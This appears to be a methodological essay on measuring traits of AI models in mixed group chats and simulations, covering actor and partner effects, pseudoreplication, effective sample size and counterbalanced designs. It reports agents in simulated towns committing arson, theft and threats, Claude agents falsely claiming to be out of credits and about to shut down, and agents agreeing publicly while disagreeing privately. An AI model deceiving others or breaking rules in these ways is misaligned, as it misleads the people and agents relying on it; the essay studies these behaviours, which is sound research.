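The overall average is 20 per cent. A's row average is 30 per cent, so its actor effect is +10. B's actor effect is 0 and C's is −10. The column averages give partner effects of +6 for X, 0 for Y and −6 for Z. Based on these effects alone, C should joke in 16 per cent of its messages to X (20 − 10 + 6). It actually jokes in 20 per cent, so the actor and partner effects leave 4 points unexplained.

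Suppose a reader sees only C's conversation with X and B's conversation with Z. C jokes in 20 per cent of its messages and B in 18 per cent, so C looks slightly funnier, even though B jokes twice as often on average. This happens because every model jokes more with X and less with Z.

A single group chat can't produce a table like this, because each model has only one set of partners. To separate the effects, each model has to talk to several partners, and each partner has to talk to several models. Back and Kenny describe two common arrangements. In a block design, which the example uses, every member of one group meets every member of another. In a round-robin design, every participant meets every other participant.

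### Why the pairing needs repeat runs

The 4 points left over for C with X could be a relationship effect, or C could just have joked more than usual in that conversation. Researchers can't distinguish the two from one conversation per pair. As Kenny (2021) explains, they need to repeat the measurement and see which part of the result recurs.

If a second conversation between C and X again leaves about 4 points unexplained, the pairing probably matters, but if it leaves −3, the first result was probably luck. Over a large table, the variance of the unexplained points in one round includes both the effect of the pairings and luck. The covariance between the unexplained points in two rounds estimates only the effect of the pairings, because luck in one round is unrelated to luck in the next. If the variance is 16 and the covariance is 12, the pairings account for 12 of the variance and luck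 for the other 4.

Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019), in *Tutorial*, analyse which co-workers employees of a technology firm said they went to for advice. About 43 per cent of the variance in their answers was between particular pairs, but each pair answered only once, so this share includes both real relationships and chance.

Kenny describes a study of short conversations between human strangers in which 55 per cent of the variance in mimicry depended on who was talking to whom. If models are similar, "Gemini copies other models" would be a poor description, because Gemini would copy some models more than others. In Act I, Sonnet's refusals reportedly spread to base models but made jailbroken agents more resistant. If so, the effect of the refusals also depended on which model read them.

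### Debates between pairs of models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) measured how models influence each other in pairs. Their mixed debates used seven models, most of them small and cheap: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5, Nemotron 3 Nano and a Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Each debate lasted 20 turns and covered one of 20 topics, such as zoos, school uniforms or the death penalty. In the system prompt, the researchers told each agent that it believed in one side, and they gave the two agents opposite sides.

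The researchers compared these debates with self-play, in which two copies of the same model argued against each other. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, using software that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, and subtracted the average for the topic. The resulting list gives the message's position in a 384-dimensional space, and a model's endpoint is the position of its last message.

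In self-play, the models' debates began in much the same region and drifted apart, each towards a region typical of its model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor-like basin. As evidence, they divide the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and report that this score exceeds 1 for every model. But the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance always includes the model's own spread, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A clustering score that can range from −1 to 1 is a better indication. It was 0.066 when the researchers grouped endpoints by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. The models' endpoints differ, but they overlap a lot.

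Three measures describe what happens when two models meet. Let *s* and *t* be the self-play endpoints of models A and B on a topic, and let *p* and *q* be their endpoints when they debate each other:

pull on A = (*p* − *s*) · (*t* − *s*) / |*t* − *s*|²

dominance of A over B = pull on B − pull on A

contraction = 1 − |*p* − *q*| / |*s* − *t*|

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. Ko and Geiping call the first measure partnerward pull. It is 0 if A doesn't move towards B's self-play endpoint and 1 if A moves all the way there. Contraction is how much closer together the two models end up than they did in self-play.

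Suppose all the endpoints lie on one line. In self-play, A ends at 0 and B at 10. When they debate each other, A ends at 3 and B at 6. The pull on A is 0.3 and the pull on B is 0.4, so A's dominance is the difference, 0.1. The gap between them shrinks from 10 to 3, a contraction of 70 per cent.

Mean contraction was 23.6 per cent, so partners usually ended somewhat closer together but remained distinct. Contraction ranged from 68.0 per cent for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3 per cent for Grok with Gemini, which ended slightly further apart. Pull was lowest for Claude Haiku (0.266) and highest for GPT-4.1 nano (0.665). Ko and Geiping conclude that Haiku resists its partners' influence and draws them towards its own habits, while nano is especially easy to influence.

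Some of the contraction may reflect subject matter instead of style. Two separate self-play debates about phones in schools can move to different topics, such as emergencies in one and digital citizenship in the other. Two models in the same debate discuss the same topic, so their last messages may be closer for that reason alone.

### What Haiku's partners picked up

The evidence on specific habits is easier to interpret. A separate model, GPT-OSS 20B, scored every message for traits such as flattery, agreement and commentary on the conversation itself. Haiku stood out for commentary. In self-play, its commentary score rose from about 0.07 in the first three turns to 0.48 in the last three, on a scale from 0 to 1.

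Models paired with Haiku began to copy its commentary. Their commentary scores were on average 0.15 higher with Haiku than in self-play, where they averaged about 0.09. The next most influential model, Nemotron, raised its partners' scores by only 0.035. Haiku's partners also picked up its use of bold type and its talk of ending the conversation. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen were the models that made their partners more flattering.

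In one debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two sides had tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and began commenting on the discussion too. Someone who read only Gemini's later messages might have called the model unusually reflective.

These scores can't show whether Gemini had adopted a habit of commenting on the conversation or was just answering Haiku's questions about how it was going. To find out, researchers could replace Haiku partway through with a model that sticks to the topic and see whether Gemini keeps commenting. In either case, the remarks would depend on which model Gemini was talking to, so they would be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

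In self-play, a model's partner is a copy of itself, and that copy can also influence its behaviour. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's finding that in more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols. One explanation is that each copy responded with slightly more enthusiasm than the other had shown. If a model behaves differently in a mixed conversation than in self-play, the cause may therefore be the new partner's influence or the loss of the copy's influence.

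### Pull without influence

Ko and Geiping's pull figures have another problem, which they don't discuss. Their formula includes a model's self-play endpoint, *s*, in both parts of the numerator, so chance variation in that endpoint can produce a positive pull even when the partner has no influence.

On a flat map, A might usually end at (0, 0) and B at (10, 0). By chance, A's self-play debate ends at (0, 5). A then debates B, isn't influenced, and ends at (0, 0) as usual. The line from A's self-play endpoint to B's slopes down towards y = 0, so A's return to its usual endpoint counts partly as movement towards B. The pull is 25/125, or 0.2. A self-play endpoint at (0, −5) would also give 0.2, so the two errors don't cancel.

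For the general case, let *S* and *T* be the typical self-play endpoints of A and B, and let *u* and *v* be the chance deviations in the endpoints that the researchers observe. If B has no influence, A's endpoint in the mixed debate is *S* plus a new deviation, *w*. The numerator of the pull formula becomes:

(*w* − *u*) · (*T* − *S* + *v* − *u*)

The deviations are independent and average zero, so every product averages zero except *u* · *u*. If *U* and *V* are the average squared sizes of *u* and *v*, the expected pull is approximately:

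*U* / (|*T* − *S*|² + *U* + *V*)

This is positive whenever A's endpoint varies by chance. The approximation works best when most of the variation is perpendicular to the line between the models, which is likely in a space with 384 dimensions. In the extreme case where A and B are the same model and don't influence each other, A's new endpoint is equally likely to be near *s* or *t*, so the average pull is 0.5.

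Ko and Geiping's published figures give a rough upper limit for this effect. A model's self-play endpoints vary between topics partly by chance and partly because the topics differ. If all of that variation were due to chance, the expected pull without any influence would be at most about 1 divided by the model's separation score.

| Model | Reported pull | Rough upper limit without influence |
|---|---|---|
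| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Nemotron | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Only Gemini and nano exceed their limits, and only Gemini does so by a wide margin. The true effect of chance may be far smaller, since topics surely account for some of the variation. But the pull figures alone can't show that the other five models moved towards their partners. The published confidence intervals don't solve this, because they measure the uncertainty of the average, not whether the formula biases it upwards.

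Ko and Geiping's appendices include a suitable check, but they apply it to sideways movement, which the pull measure leaves out. They replaced each endpoint from a mixed debate with one from the same model's self-play on another topic, where no other model could have influenced it. The average sideways movement was 0.752 with these replacements and 0.817 in the real mixed debates, so most of the apparent sideways movement was ordinary variation. A second self-play debate on each topic would largely fix the pull measure, because the researchers could then use a different run for each *s* in the numerator.

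The evidence for Haiku's dominance is much stronger than the evidence for nano's malleability. Chance makes the model with more variable endpoints look like the one that moved. Haiku's endpoints vary about four times as much as Gemini's, so chance should have made Gemini look dominant, yet Haiku dominated by 0.484. Haiku also dominated GPT-4o mini by 0.507, although its endpoints vary more than GPT-4o mini's too. Its lead over Qwen was only 0.042, with an interval that includes zero, although Ko and Geiping write that Haiku dominated all its partners.

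GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one of the 17 listed pairs, with GPT-4o mini, while the other models each have at least five partners. Its high pull could be an actor effect, GPT-4o mini's partner effect or something particular to the pair. GPT-4o mini's dominance over nano was 0.364, but chance could account for up to about 0.35 of that because nano's endpoints vary much more than GPT-4o mini's. The two models ended much closer together than in self-play, but these figures don't show that nano would yield to Claude or Grok.

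### Single-model and mixed societies

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) studied larger groups over a much longer time. It placed ten agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and gave them over 120 tools for moving, talking, voting, publishing and trading. The agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

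The researchers ran five versions of the town for up to 15 days. In four of them, all ten agents ran on the same model. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT, three Grok and three Gemini agents. The table gives violations as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | Survivors in its own world | Violations in its own world | Violations in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
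| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Three agents survived in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues call the changes in behaviour "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Emergence AI, which built the platform, goes further in its summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The company also says the results are not causal claims about the models.

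### What the Claude agents did

All of Claude's recorded violations in the mixed world came from one agent, Kade, in one dispute. Flora, a Gemini agent, had been setting buildings on fire for days and had burned Kade's home and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole credits from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none.

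In the Claude-only world, the agent with Kade's role had a clean record over 1,826 actions. This comparison is weak on its own, because an agent that broke rules at Kade's rate would still have had a 26 per cent chance of a clean record if each violation were independent, or 64 per cent if the whole dispute counts as one event. The nine other Claude agents in that world also committed no crimes, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

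But those agents also faced no arsonist. Claude may have had the same tendency to retaliate in both worlds, but a reason to do so only in the mixed one. Both of Kade's thefts were from the agent that had burned its home, which looks more like retaliation than learning. Thefts from agents that had done nothing to Kade would be better evidence that it had picked up a new norm.

This supports observing models in mixed groups. Researchers would have learned little about how a Claude agent responds to arson from watching ten peaceful Claude agents, however long they watched. But in the mixed world they observed Claude's response to Flora rather than a general tendency to steal.

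Agents also deceived each other. In the Claude-only world, agents told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down, when records showed they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such lies, more than in any other world. In the mixed world, they confirmed 12 deceptions, ten by Gemini agents and none by Claude agents. Claude therefore behaved slightly worse in the mixed world when judged by crime, but better when judged by these lies. Both differences are uncertain because the mixed world had only two Claude agents and many of the Claude-only lies repeated one claim to several listeners.

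### Why Grok looked calmer

Grok changed the most. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the other agents' better behaviour restrained it. Retaliation could also explain the difference. In the Grok-only world, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first day, Anchor hit back at once, and within 90 minutes the dispute had grown to include threats and a theft by a third agent. A fight started by a Grok agent may last longer against another Grok than against a calmer model. In that case, the behaviour in the Grok-only world reflects both Grok's actor effect and the effect of the nine other Groks.

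The Grok-only world ended after about four days, while the mixed world ran for the full 15. The Grok-only world's higher violation rate therefore covers only the opening days, so the period measured, as well as the mix of models, may have contributed to the difference.

Copies of one model may agree with each other as readily as they fight. In the Claude-only world, 98 per cent of votes on proposals were in favour. This may be because the ten copies had the same preferences, rather than because Claude is agreeable. El Kandoussi's mixed groups likewise showed more varied behaviour than groups of copies.

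### Roles, counts and company

Roles are a confound in the mixed world, because each role belonged to only one model. The prompt for Lovely, a Claude agent, described it as the city's "memory and conscience". Flora's prompt included instructions to use resources to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals". If the two models had swapped roles, their records might have been different.

Akkil and colleagues argue that violations depend on the model rather than the role. They cite Kade's role, which had a violation rate of 0.07 per cent with Claude and 3.6 per cent with Grok. But the Claude figure comes from the mixed world and the Grok figure from the Grok-only world, so the other models present also differed.

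The three Gemini agents also differed widely, although they ran on the same model in the same town. Flora's violation rate was 7.8 per cent, Mira's was 3.1 and Anchor's was 0.6. Their roles don't easily explain this, since Anchor had the lowest rate but was the only one whose prompt recommended "physical confrontations". Each agent's history, including whom it met and what they did to it, may have mattered as much.

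The published totals also differ. Akkil and colleagues count 237 violations in the mixed world, while Emergence AI reports 352 crimes. The paper's table attributes 28 arsons to Flora, but its account of the dispute with Kade gives 56. The table is supposed to include only punches, thefts and arson, yet Kade's total of three includes a threat. These discrepancies don't affect the broad contrast between Gemini and Claude, but they matter for Claude's change, which consists entirely of three acts in one representative run.

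### What a model is told about its partner

Some of a partner's influence on a model comes from how the prompt describes the partner, regardless of which model the partner runs on. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models, always pairing a model with itself. The two agents had different roles in decisions about a promotion, a political bill or a research paper. At each turn, an agent stated its position publicly and gave an off-the-record answer that its partner would never see.

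With no further context, an agent's public and private positions differed about 3 per cent of the time. When the prompt gave one agent a reason to stay on good terms with the other, such as a future grant application, that agent's positions differed roughly 40 per cent of the time. It often agreed in public but disagreed in private.

The effect varied between models. In these conditions, Claude Opus 4.6's positions differed from the baseline 9 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's differed more than 90 per cent of the time. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, so the partner's model can't explain the change. In a mixed chat, a bot whose prompt describes another member as its manager might look agreeable because of that description.

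Even a meaningless group label can affect how much a model conforms to its peers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models answered questions after seeing scripted answers from several supposed peers. Such a label affected their conformity more than being told about a real difference in architecture. Each test was a single exchange, so the effect might fade or grow in a longer conversation. An operator could test whether Claude is responding to Gemini's messages or to the name "Gemini" by swapping two bots' names without changing the models.

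## Why one long conversation counts as one observation

Suppose an operator swaps the names of two bots halfway through an evening, and Claude then writes 300 unusually friendly messages as "Gemini". These messages count as one observation because the operator made only one swap, and something else may have lifted the mood at about the same time, such as a joke that everyone kept repeating. Each message becomes part of the context for later ones, so the joke could affect all 300.

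### How a small accident spreads

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had AI agents attempt 500 programming tasks, ten times with each combination of model and software. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same task began with the same 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first then looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. The temperature was 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, but rounding and the way servers group requests still caused differences.

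In a group, the other members can pick up such an accident. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five agents discuss policy options for 20 rounds. On their own hardware, the researchers could make a discussion repeat exactly, but when they reworded or reformatted the scenario without changing its meaning, the discussions diverged and often ended in different recommendations.

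On commercial services, repeat runs of the same committee drifted apart even when the researchers changed nothing. In one scenario, the growth rate implies that the distance between the runs' average preferences increased about 1.5-fold between rounds 3 and 20 when all five agents ran on the same model, and fivefold when they ran on different models. Giving the mixed committees different roles reduced the implied increase to about 2.4-fold, so more variety doesn't always make runs less alike.

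In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) made small changes to a model's internal state that altered its wording, then followed 15 of the altered replies through the rest of a discussion. The text stayed different in all 15, and three discussions ended with a different decision. Because the researchers selected these cases, the results show that a small change can spread but not how often it does.

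### Pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, describes a test of whether leaves rot faster in one metre of water than in ten. A researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth and finds a clear difference. The result is good evidence that the two spots differ but weak evidence that the depths do, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. Ecologists call treating the eight bags as eight independent tests of depth pseudoreplication. Hurlbert found it in 27 per cent of 176 published experiments, and in 48 per cent of those that used statistical tests.

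Each message in a chat corresponds to a bag, and each run corresponds to a spot. A researcher comparing two models needs several runs, just as Hurlbert's researcher needs several spots at each depth.

Hurlbert also warned about chance events during an experiment. In another example, a researcher adds pesticide to the four fish tanks at one end of a bench, and somebody leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde nearby. Any harm from the fumes then looks like an effect of the pesticide. Measuring the water in each tank a hundred times wouldn't separate the two effects.

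Schank and Koehnle object in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* that this idea became a criterion for accepting or rejecting research with very little critical analysis. Hurlbert himself later pointed out that some experiments without replicates still allow valid tests. The objection is reasonable if people treat messages as either fully independent or worthless, since most are somewhere in between.

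### What 300 messages are worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent messages that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the total number of messages, *m* is the number per run, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between messages in the same run. If *ρ* is 0, messages from the same run are no more alike than messages from different runs, and if it is 1, every message in a run gives the same result. Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, discusses the design effect alongside Hurlbert's work.

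The formula comes from the variance of an average. For *m* independent messages, each with variance *σ*², the average has variance *σ*²/*m*. If every pair of messages has correlation *ρ*, the shared variation makes the variance of the average (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) times larger.

| Correlation within a run | 300 messages from one run | 20 runs of 15 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 263 |
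| 0.1 | 10 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 38 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 |

With a correlation of 0.1, extending the single run from 300 messages to 3,000 raises its effective size only from 9.7 to 9.97. The effective size can't exceed 1/*ρ*, or 10, however long the run is.

If a model jokes in 20 per cent of its messages over many runs and *ρ* is 0.1, the standard deviation of its joke rate across long runs is about 13 percentage points. An observer who treated 300 messages from one evening as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.3 points, when the correct figure is 12.8. If two identical models each had one such evening in separate chats, an ordinary significance test would find a difference between them about 70 per cent of the time.

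Chance events in a chat affect both of the models being compared, so their effects may partly cancel out. But a chance event can also make the models behave more differently, for example if one becomes the group's comedian and the other stops joking.

The figure of 10 depends on *ρ*, which can't be estimated from a single run. The variance of a run's average is the variance between runs plus the variance within a run divided by *m*. More messages shrink only the second term, and estimating the first requires comparing at least two runs. So one long conversation counts as one observation if the question is whether a trait would recur in a new conversation.

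### When a conversation forgets

The formula assumes that any two messages in a run are equally alike, however far apart they are. A defender of long chats could fairly reply that conversations move on. If each message mainly resembles the one before it, a different formula applies:

effective sample size = *n*(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

where *n* is the number of messages and *r* is the correlation between consecutive ones. With *r* at 0.8, 200 messages are worth about 22 and 2,000 are worth about 222, so a longer chat keeps adding information about that conversation. Which formula fits better depends on how long an accident lasts. A joke may stop mattering once it drops out of a 400-message window, but a false belief in a Village agent's notes can last for months.

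In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) applied the second formula to 202 conversations between five people and four AI assistants. When turns were treated as independent, 81 statistical links between features of the text and manipulative replies looked reliable. Only 47 still did after Schessl allowed for the dependence between turns, so 42 per cent failed. In a separate set of 50 conversations, 57 per cent of the links that had passed the stricter test appeared again, compared with 30 per cent of those that had passed only the looser one. Schessl acknowledges that the exact failure rate may not apply to other conversations.

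### Error bars for whole conversations

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for tests whose questions come in related groups. It sums each group's deviations from the overall average before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction add up. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Miller also recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions, which for a mixed chat means reporting the number of runs.

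This method doesn't work with a single run, because the deviations from the average within one group add up to zero and the formula gives a standard error of practically zero. Even several runs may not be enough. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time do so 8 to 12 per cent of the time. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

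More recent guidance includes the groups in the statistical model instead of correcting for them afterwards. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses mixed models, which can divide the variation in results among its sources. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to comparisons of more than two AI models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini in a shared chat.

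Separate conversations aren't always independent either. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals, points out that the same people submit many conversations, often with nearly identical prompts. In Act I, separate threads gave better evidence than one long thread because history didn't carry over between channels, but many of them involved the same few regulars.

### How much repeat runs differ

Other kinds of test suggest that individual conversations vary a lot, but averages over many of them can be stable. *FIGS* (2026), which tests whether assistants give in to users over ten turns, repeated each scenario three times with each assistant. Only 2 per cent of 1,800 pairs of repeat conversations matched. Yet each assistant's overall rate of giving in varied by no more than 5 points, and the ranking of the three assistants never changed.

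In tests of AI agents, too, scores can vary much more between runs on a single task than on a whole benchmark. Across 500 tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found a standard deviation between runs of only about 1 point for the two models it tested. But on one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored from 0.000 to 0.679 in three runs, although the researchers reset the software to the same state each time. A single evening's chat is more like one task than a whole benchmark.

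In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues asked models the same questions up to 64 times each. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, about 70 per cent of the variance came from repeating the same question and 30 per cent from differences between questions. With GPT-5, the share from repetition fell to 37 per cent, so the share due to chance also depends on the model.

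Some measures of character vary much less. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard personality questionnaire five times under neutral conditions, and the scores hardly changed. But a questionnaire repeats the same items, while each group chat develops its own jokes and quarrels. None of these studies measured *ρ* for warmth or humour in a mixed chat, so the value of 0.1 used above is only an illustration.

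Lowering the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues still found substantial variation, and Miller warns that changing the temperature can alter the behaviour under study. Even if a chat were perfectly repeatable, running it 20 times would produce 20 copies of one transcript, which would still count as one observation.

### The Village's 12.5 per cent

Tekofsky warned that the AI Village "is not a controlled experiment". Its agents shared one chat and carried their notes from one goal to the next, so the 24 weeks of word counts are closer to one long run than to 24 separate ones. Even so, OpenAI models scored highest on measures of cheerfulness, vocabulary and formality.

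Tekofsky estimated how easily this could happen by chance. Six of the 12 models came from OpenAI, so an OpenAI model should top any one measure half the time, and all three 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Tekofsky offered the calculation as a caution against reading too much into the pattern, but for several reasons it still makes the pattern look like stronger evidence than it is.

This calculation assumes that every model has the same chance of coming top. But averages from short records vary more, so agents with little text are more likely to come first or last by luck. Five of the eight agents with short records were OpenAI models. In the extreme case where only those eight could top a measure, the probability would be (5/8)³, or 24 per cent.

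The calculation also treats the measures as independent, but they are related. GPT-5's formality came partly from its long sentences and lack of contractions, and Tekofsky notes that avoiding contractions adds words to a sentence. If three measures always had the same winner, the chance of OpenAI winning all three would be 50 per cent.

The choice of measures matters most. The 12.5 per cent applies to three measures chosen before looking at the data, but Tekofsky examined about ten, including emojis, slang and negative sentiment. If ten measures were independent and OpenAI models had an even chance of ranking first on each, they would rank first on at least three of them 94.5 per cent of the time. That figure would be even higher if ranking last could also count, such as by using the least slang.

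Tekofsky also mentions that GPT-4o was already known for flattery. This reputation is better evidence of a trait than the three wins because it comes from other conversations.

### What a representative run leaves out

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration of Emergence World's simulated towns several times and report that the numbers varied but the broad outcomes were consistent. However, all the published figures come from one "representative run" of each world, and the researchers state that they make no statistical claims about model rankings.

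The repeat runs make the results more credible than a single run would, but a reader can't tell by how much. "Several" might mean three. An outcome that occurs in three runs out of three could still have a true probability as low as 37 per cent, since at that probability it would occur in all three about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³). "Consistent" is vague too. The mixed world might have ended in disorder every time but with anywhere from one to eight survivors, in which case the published figure of three survivors would mean little.

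More runs would matter most for the smallest findings, such as Claude's three violations in the mixed world. If Claude agents retaliated in every run of that world, the change in Claude's conduct would look solid. But if they retaliated only in the published run, the change might not have happened had the quarrel on the tenth day been different.

To judge the results, a reader would need:

- the number of runs of each world
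- the survivors, violations and other main results for every run
- how the researchers chose the representative run, and whether they had already seen the results
- what would have counted as an inconsistent outcome
- the logs of all the runs, since the researchers released only those of the representative ones

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) comes much closer to this. Its researchers simulated 30 days of an online forum 30 times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the sequence of random choices. They stored each run in full and gave 99 per cent confidence intervals for their main results. *SocioVerse2* (2026) reports single runs for its longest simulations because repeating them would exceed a typical research budget, but it discloses this limitation.

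### When the models are no longer available

A researcher who skips the repeat runs may not be able to do them later. Companies withdraw old models and update others, and anyone who used a model through a company's service has no copy to run. Akkil and colleagues say that exact reproductions depend on the companies keeping the same versions available, and they plan to name the closest successor when a version disappears. But a successor is a different model, so if a newer Claude never retaliated in the mixed world, nobody could tell whether the original result was a fluke or the new model was less prone to retaliate.

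Mixed chats are especially vulnerable to a model becoming unavailable because they need every member. If each of four models has an 80 per cent chance of still being available in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four will be available is 41 per cent. Replacing one also changes who the other three are talking to. Open models are safer because anyone with the files and suitable hardware can still run them after a host stops offering them.

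What people ask of a model also changes over time. *RAW* reports that refusals by one dated snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.4 per cent in November 2023 to 25.4 per cent in March 2024. Its analysis already controlled for what people had asked, and adding the date barely changed its main estimates, so changing requests may account for much of the rise. A later group chat with the same models could also differ because people make different requests.

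### What one run can establish

One run can show that a particular model, with its prompt and software, can behave in a certain way among those participants. If the logs are accurate, Kade's thefts show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 can steal in such a town. A developer deciding whether agents need a safeguard against theft can act on that without knowing how often they steal.

One run leaves the frequency of a behaviour almost entirely unknown. A behaviour that appeared in the only run might occur in every run, or in as few as one in 20, since one that rare still has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a single run. It could be much rarer if people held thousands of chats and published only the strangest. A behaviour's absence is equally hard to interpret, because one that occurs in 95 per cent of runs will still be missing from one run in 20.

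## Designing a controlled comparison

To find out how often Claude steals in a simulated town, or whether it steals more than Gemini, a researcher has to plan a set of runs in advance. The design below compares four models, A, B, C and D, and would suit most traits readers think they see in mixed chats, such as warmth, humour or a habit of taking charge.

### Choosing the question

A claim such as "Claude is warmer than GPT" could refer to any of these:

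- character alone: how each model behaves with a person and no other models
- character in company: how each behaves among other models, averaged over different partners
- role in a particular group: what each does among these four members

A model's role in one group can differ from its character in company generally. A model might be reserved in most groups but keep one cheerful because the other three members never joke. It really would play that role there, but anyone who expected the same cheer elsewhere would be disappointed. The researcher has to choose whether to study role or character before starting, because each needs different runs. Readers of mixed chats usually want to know about character, but a single group can only show them roles.

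### Keeping conditions equal

Every model gets the same short system prompt, which states its name and lists the other members but assigns no role or personality. The names should be neutral, and the researcher should rotate them among the models between runs. Letters are a poor choice because, as *LLMs Trust Their Own* warns, language models may associate them with ranks or grades. Names like Alder and Rowan would work, and the researcher can keep A to D as private labels.

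The prompt also shouldn't reveal what the experiment measures. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave models Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which the rest of a group agrees on a wrong answer about the lengths of lines. Naming the experiment in the prompt made no difference to two Llama models. But gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment, sometimes writing out the correct answer before going along with the group. A prompt that mentions leadership might similarly create a difference in how much models lead.

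One wording may happen to suit one model, so it's worth trying several wordings. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) shows a way to test variations with fewer runs than testing every combination would take. It fixed a standard set-up for mixed groups of three agents, then changed one factor at a time, such as the group's size or the speaking order.

The researcher also fixes each model's exact version, temperature, maximum reply length and amount of reasoning before a reply. Providers don't all offer the same controls, so the researcher reports any remaining differences with the results. A few extra runs at a different value can show whether a setting matters. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), an experiment on groups of Claude agents, used a temperature of 0.9 and added nine runs at 0.3 as a check.

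Every run starts without saved notes, and every model receives the whole conversation in the same format. The software requests one message at a time, in an assigned order, so faster models have no advantage. The software retries failed requests. If a model still doesn't answer, the researcher repeats the run with the same order and reports how often this happens.

Researchers can leave out human turns or script them. In a planning task, the scripted human might set the task at the start, announce a setback after the fourth round and ask for a decision after the eighth. Each line has to make sense whatever the models have written, as "The budget has just been cut by a third" does. "Good idea, Rowan" would make no sense if Rowan hadn't suggested anything, and it would also give one member extra attention.

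### Counterbalancing the speaking order

Speaking first gave the stronger agent 21 points more influence in the debates that Xu and colleagues ran, so the models need to take turns at it. Four models can speak in 24 different orders, but these four are enough if each model speaks only once:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABDC | A | B | D | C |
| BCAD | B | C | A | D |
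| CDBA | C | D | B | A |
| DACB | D | A | C | B |

Each model holds each position once and directly follows every other model once. B, for example, comes straight after A in ABDC, after D in CDBA and after C in DACB. Rotating the order through ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC also gives each model every position once, but B follows A three times and never follows C or D. If A makes the most jokes in the group, B will keep getting the chance to respond to them.

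*Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) shows how to construct such orders for experiments that apply several treatments in turn to the same material, where one treatment may still have an effect when the next begins. An even number of treatments needs as many orders as there are treatments, and an odd number needs twice as many, so five models would need ten orders. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* gives further examples.

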